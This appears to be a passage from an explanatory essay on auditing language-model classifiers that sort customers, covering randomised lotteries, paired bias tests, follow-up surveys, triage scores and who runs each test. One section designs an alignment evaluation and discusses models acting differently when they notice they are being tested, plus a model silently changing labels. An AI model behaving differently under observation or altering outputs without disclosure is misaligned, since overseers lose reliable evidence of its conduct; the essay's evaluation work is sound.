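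Many language models that sort people give only a label, with no score or threshold. The office can then run each message through the model ten times. Messages labeled "agent" every time are clear cases, while those labeled "agent" four to six times are close calls, and the office can hold its lottery among them. If the model's answers vary from run to run, past labels for close calls may already have been partly random. If two customers' messages each had a 50% chance of being labeled "agent" and only one was, luck decided which, so the office can compare what happened to the two customers without a new experiment.

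### Is it fair to randomise?

In a lottery, the office deliberately gives some people the worse label. The best defence is that the office is already guessing close to the threshold, where a score of 61 is no real evidence that someone needs an agent more than a person who scores 59. The office should leave out anyone with a deadline or an obvious emergency, and decide beforehand when to stop the lottery. Utah's courts allowed a randomised trial when defendants' liberty was at stake, so it is hard to argue that a helpdesk can't run one.

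The office could also move a random few customers from "self-service" to "agent" and demote nobody. This harms no one if agents have time to spare. If the queue is overloaded, each promotion makes someone else wait longer, perhaps someone who would otherwise have got an answer in time.

Because of the same displacement, the result doesn't apply to everyone at once. A lottery measures the effect of changing one person's label while everyone else's stays the same. If it shows that "priority" raises the chance of an appointment by 20 points, labelling everybody "priority" won't raise everybody's chance by 20 points, because the number of appointments hasn't changed.

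### How many pairs a paired test needs

The label effect applies to anyone who gets the label. To find out whether some kinds of people get it more often for no good reason, the office needs a paired test. For example, it could compare the labels given to the same message under two different names, or with and without spelling mistakes.

Most pairs will get the same result both times, and these carry no information about which version the model favours. Let p be the share of pairs in which only the first version gets the better label, and q the share in which only the second does. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 5% significance, the number of pairs is roughly

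n = (1.96·√(p + q) + 0.84·√(p + q − (p − q)²))² / (p − q)².

If p is 6% and q is 3%, n is about 780. Around 70 of those pairs will change, typically 47 in one direction and 23 in the other. The test calculates the probability of a split like that if each changed pair were equally likely to go in either direction.

A model can easily pass a small test. With 200 pairs, the same model would typically produce 12 changes in one direction and six in the other. A split at least that uneven would occur 24% of the time even if the detail made no difference, so the office would report no significant bias.

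Randomness in the model means the test needs more pairs. If rerunning an identical message adds three points to both p and q, the shares become 9% and 6%, and the office needs about 1,300 pairs to find the same three-point difference. An office that tests 20 details should also expect about one false alarm, so before acting on a positive result, it should repeat that test on fresh messages.

Testing a language model on 780 pairs takes 1,560 short requests, which software can handle easily. Sending that many invented customers to human staff would be a serious burden, but the office can include a few dozen pairs in staff training or quality checks. It should do so because the staff who would replace a biased model may be even more biased. A small comparison won't settle which is fairer, though it may reveal a large difference.

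An evaluation should also combine the results of the two tests. As in the State Farm example, the gap in service that a label causes is the label effect multiplied by the difference in how often each group gets the label. If agents eventually read the "self-service" messages too and the label effect is zero, the model's bias does not harm the disadvantaged group, except perhaps by making them wait.

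### Busy weeks and people who disappear

A label that was harmless in a quiet March can become a gatekeeper in a busy January, because waits for low-priority cases rise steeply with load. The office can get a first idea of this without involving anyone by replaying last month's cases with fewer places. If 185 people got help, it can raise the cutoff to 56, as in the bell-curve example, and count those who would have missed out.

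A replay can't show who would have given up while waiting. To learn that, the office has to repeat its live measurements in a busy week. It also has to record staffing levels with each result so that the next manager knows when the result no longer applies. It should repeat the measurements after any change in what a label triggers, such as when the lender closes its phone line, as well as after software changes.

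The office must then find out what happened to the people with the low label, including those who left, because its records may show only that their cases were closed.

The lender could pick 200 "self-service" customers at random and try to ring them all. If it reached 120, and 30 of them said they never solved their problem, that would be 25% of the people it reached. The other 80 may be quite different, so the true figure for all 200 could be anywhere from 15%, if all 80 solved their problem, to 55%, if none did. Ringing another 200 customers the same way wouldn't narrow this range much, because a similar share wouldn't answer.

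The lender would do better to choose 20 of the 80 people who didn't answer at random and try much harder to reach them, with letters, evening calls and perhaps a small payment. If it reaches all 20 and ten still have the problem, it can estimate that 40 of the 80 do, which brings the overall figure to 70 out of 200, or 35%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 people, but it is less biased than the 25% found among those who picked up the phone.

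### Would the model warn anyone?

A language model can sometimes tell from its prompt that a neutral label has consequences, because the office may have included staff notes, opening hours or a help page that reveals what the label does. An alignment evaluation could test whether the model points this out.

A tester would take an ordinary sorting task and add one sentence to the background notes. In half the runs, the sentence says that customers labelled "self-service" can also phone an agent. In the other half, it says that the phone line has closed and that agents no longer see these customers' messages. A useful model would do the task without a warning in the first case and warn its user in the second. The tester should record how often the model warns in each case, because users will soon ignore a model that always warns them.

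The prompt also has to let the model add a warning. Many offices tell a model to reply with a single label so that other software can read it, and a model that obeys can't add a comment. Part of the remedy is therefore to add a field for remarks and have a person read it.

Warning the user is better than quietly changing the labels. The office may have another way to help these customers that the prompt doesn't mention. If the model changed the labels without saying so, the office also wouldn't know why more people were being sent to agents.

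Even imperfect warnings from models could help inspectors choose which classifiers to audit. In the earlier example, 40 of 2,000 registered systems were gatekeepers, and inspectors who chose 100 at random found about two. If models flagged 90% of the gatekeepers and 10% of the other systems, they would produce 36 correct warnings and 196 false ones. Inspectors who chose 100 of these 232 flagged systems at random would find about 16 gatekeepers.

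These percentages are invented, and a laboratory test may make a model look better than it is, because models often notice when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

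Most readers would suspect a test if a prompt showed a company gladly cutting off its poorest customers, so the clue about the phone line should sit among dull, real notes. Replaying real work would be even better. OpenAI did this for a different purpose when it simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted signs of misaligned behaviour. A developer could do the same with sorting tasks if enough customers agreed to share them.

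### Counting what each action would achieve

A label can determine who gets a service even when the service does them little good, so an evaluation of how well an office sorts people also has to measure what the service changes. Risk scores predict only what will happen to someone if nobody intervenes, and offices then assume that the people at highest risk should get the intervention.

Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which take into account what would happen under each possible action. The simplest version has two actions and two outcomes, which gives four types of person that they call safe, preventable, hopeless and backlash. The table applies these types to two invented groups of 100 borrowers who have written to Lena's lender.

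| Type | If labelled "self-service" | If labelled "agent" | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Pays | Pays | 50 | 65 |
| Preventable | Misses payment | Pays | 10 | 25 |
| Hopeless | Misses payment | Misses payment | 40 | 5 |
| Backlash | Pays | Misses payment | 0 | 5 |

A backlash case might be someone who would have managed to pay, but instead agrees on a later date with the agent and then forgets it.

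If agents speak to no one, 50 people in group X and 30 in group Y miss a payment, so a risk score puts X first. Speaking to everyone in a group reduces missed payments from 50 to 40 in X and from 30 to 10 in Y. A lender that has time for 100 conversations and wants to prevent as many missed payments as possible should therefore speak to group Y, although its members are at lower risk.

No one can observe which type a particular person is, because each person gets only one label. The lender would learn from a lottery that agents reduce missed payments in group Y from 30 to 10, but not whether they help 25 people and harm 5, or help 20 and harm nobody.

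Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an office's values to be additive. The office gives a separate value to the outcome under each action, including the action it didn't take, and adds these values up. It then needs to know only the average outcomes under each action, not how many people are of each type. However, an office can't use additive values to add an extra penalty only for people whom an agent made worse off.

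The method also assumes that, once the researchers account for everything the decision-maker saw, nothing else links the choice of action to how the person would have fared. This was plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the judges' files, including the police's written accounts of each arrest. Few offices keep such complete records. The lender would have to store the message, the account history and anything else on the agent's screen.

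A triage score also doesn't determine who deserves help. "Hopeless" means only that the agent can't prevent this one outcome. Someone who will miss the payment anyway may still benefit from hearing what happens next, and an office can assign a value to that benefit. Imai and colleagues didn't build a triage score for any particular setting, so an office that wanted one would have to choose its own values and collect its own data.

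### Who could run each test

Developers can fairly object that they don't see how customers use their models. The company that trained the lender's model, for example, doesn't know that the lender has closed its phone line. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) start from the same difficulty in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They argue that nobody can prescribe a fair outcome for every context a general-purpose model is used in, because fairness depends on the context. It is still possible to specify which processes the provider should follow and which the deploying organisation should follow. For operational labels, these responsibilities might be divided as follows.

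| Step | Model developer | Organisation using the label | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace cases | No | Yes | With access to records |
| Measure the label effect | No | Yes | With access to data |
| Paired tests | With typical prompts | With its own prompt | By posing as customers |
| Replay with fewer places | With invented cases | With real cases | With access to records |
| Follow up low labels | No | Yes | By surveying the public |
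| Warning test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer could do more than it does now, even without seeing any deployment. It could add sorting tasks with no "unknown" option to its bias tests, publish selection rates at several cutoffs instead of an average gap, and give customers a set of paired messages to run with their own prompts.

Many organisations buy a finished product from a vendor that built it on someone else's model. The vendor may be best placed to find a label's consequences. If enough customers agreed to share their scores and results, it could measure the same label's effect in busy and quiet offices, which no single customer can do.

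The organisation that uses the label has the best data for testing its effects but the least reason to do so, because finding a large effect would give it a problem to fix and may give evidence to someone who sues. Regulators could change this by asking for the results of specific tests. Some US insurance regulators have begun asking companies how they manage AI.

Outsiders can sometimes test a system without permission. UnidosUS tested Florida's phone lines with only two staff members, and a tenants' group could test landlords' chatbots in the same way. But such testers take up places in the queue, so they should make no more calls than a small office can handle and hang up once they have their answer. They also can't see what happens to customers who get through, such as whether they miss payments, because the customers in these tests are invented.
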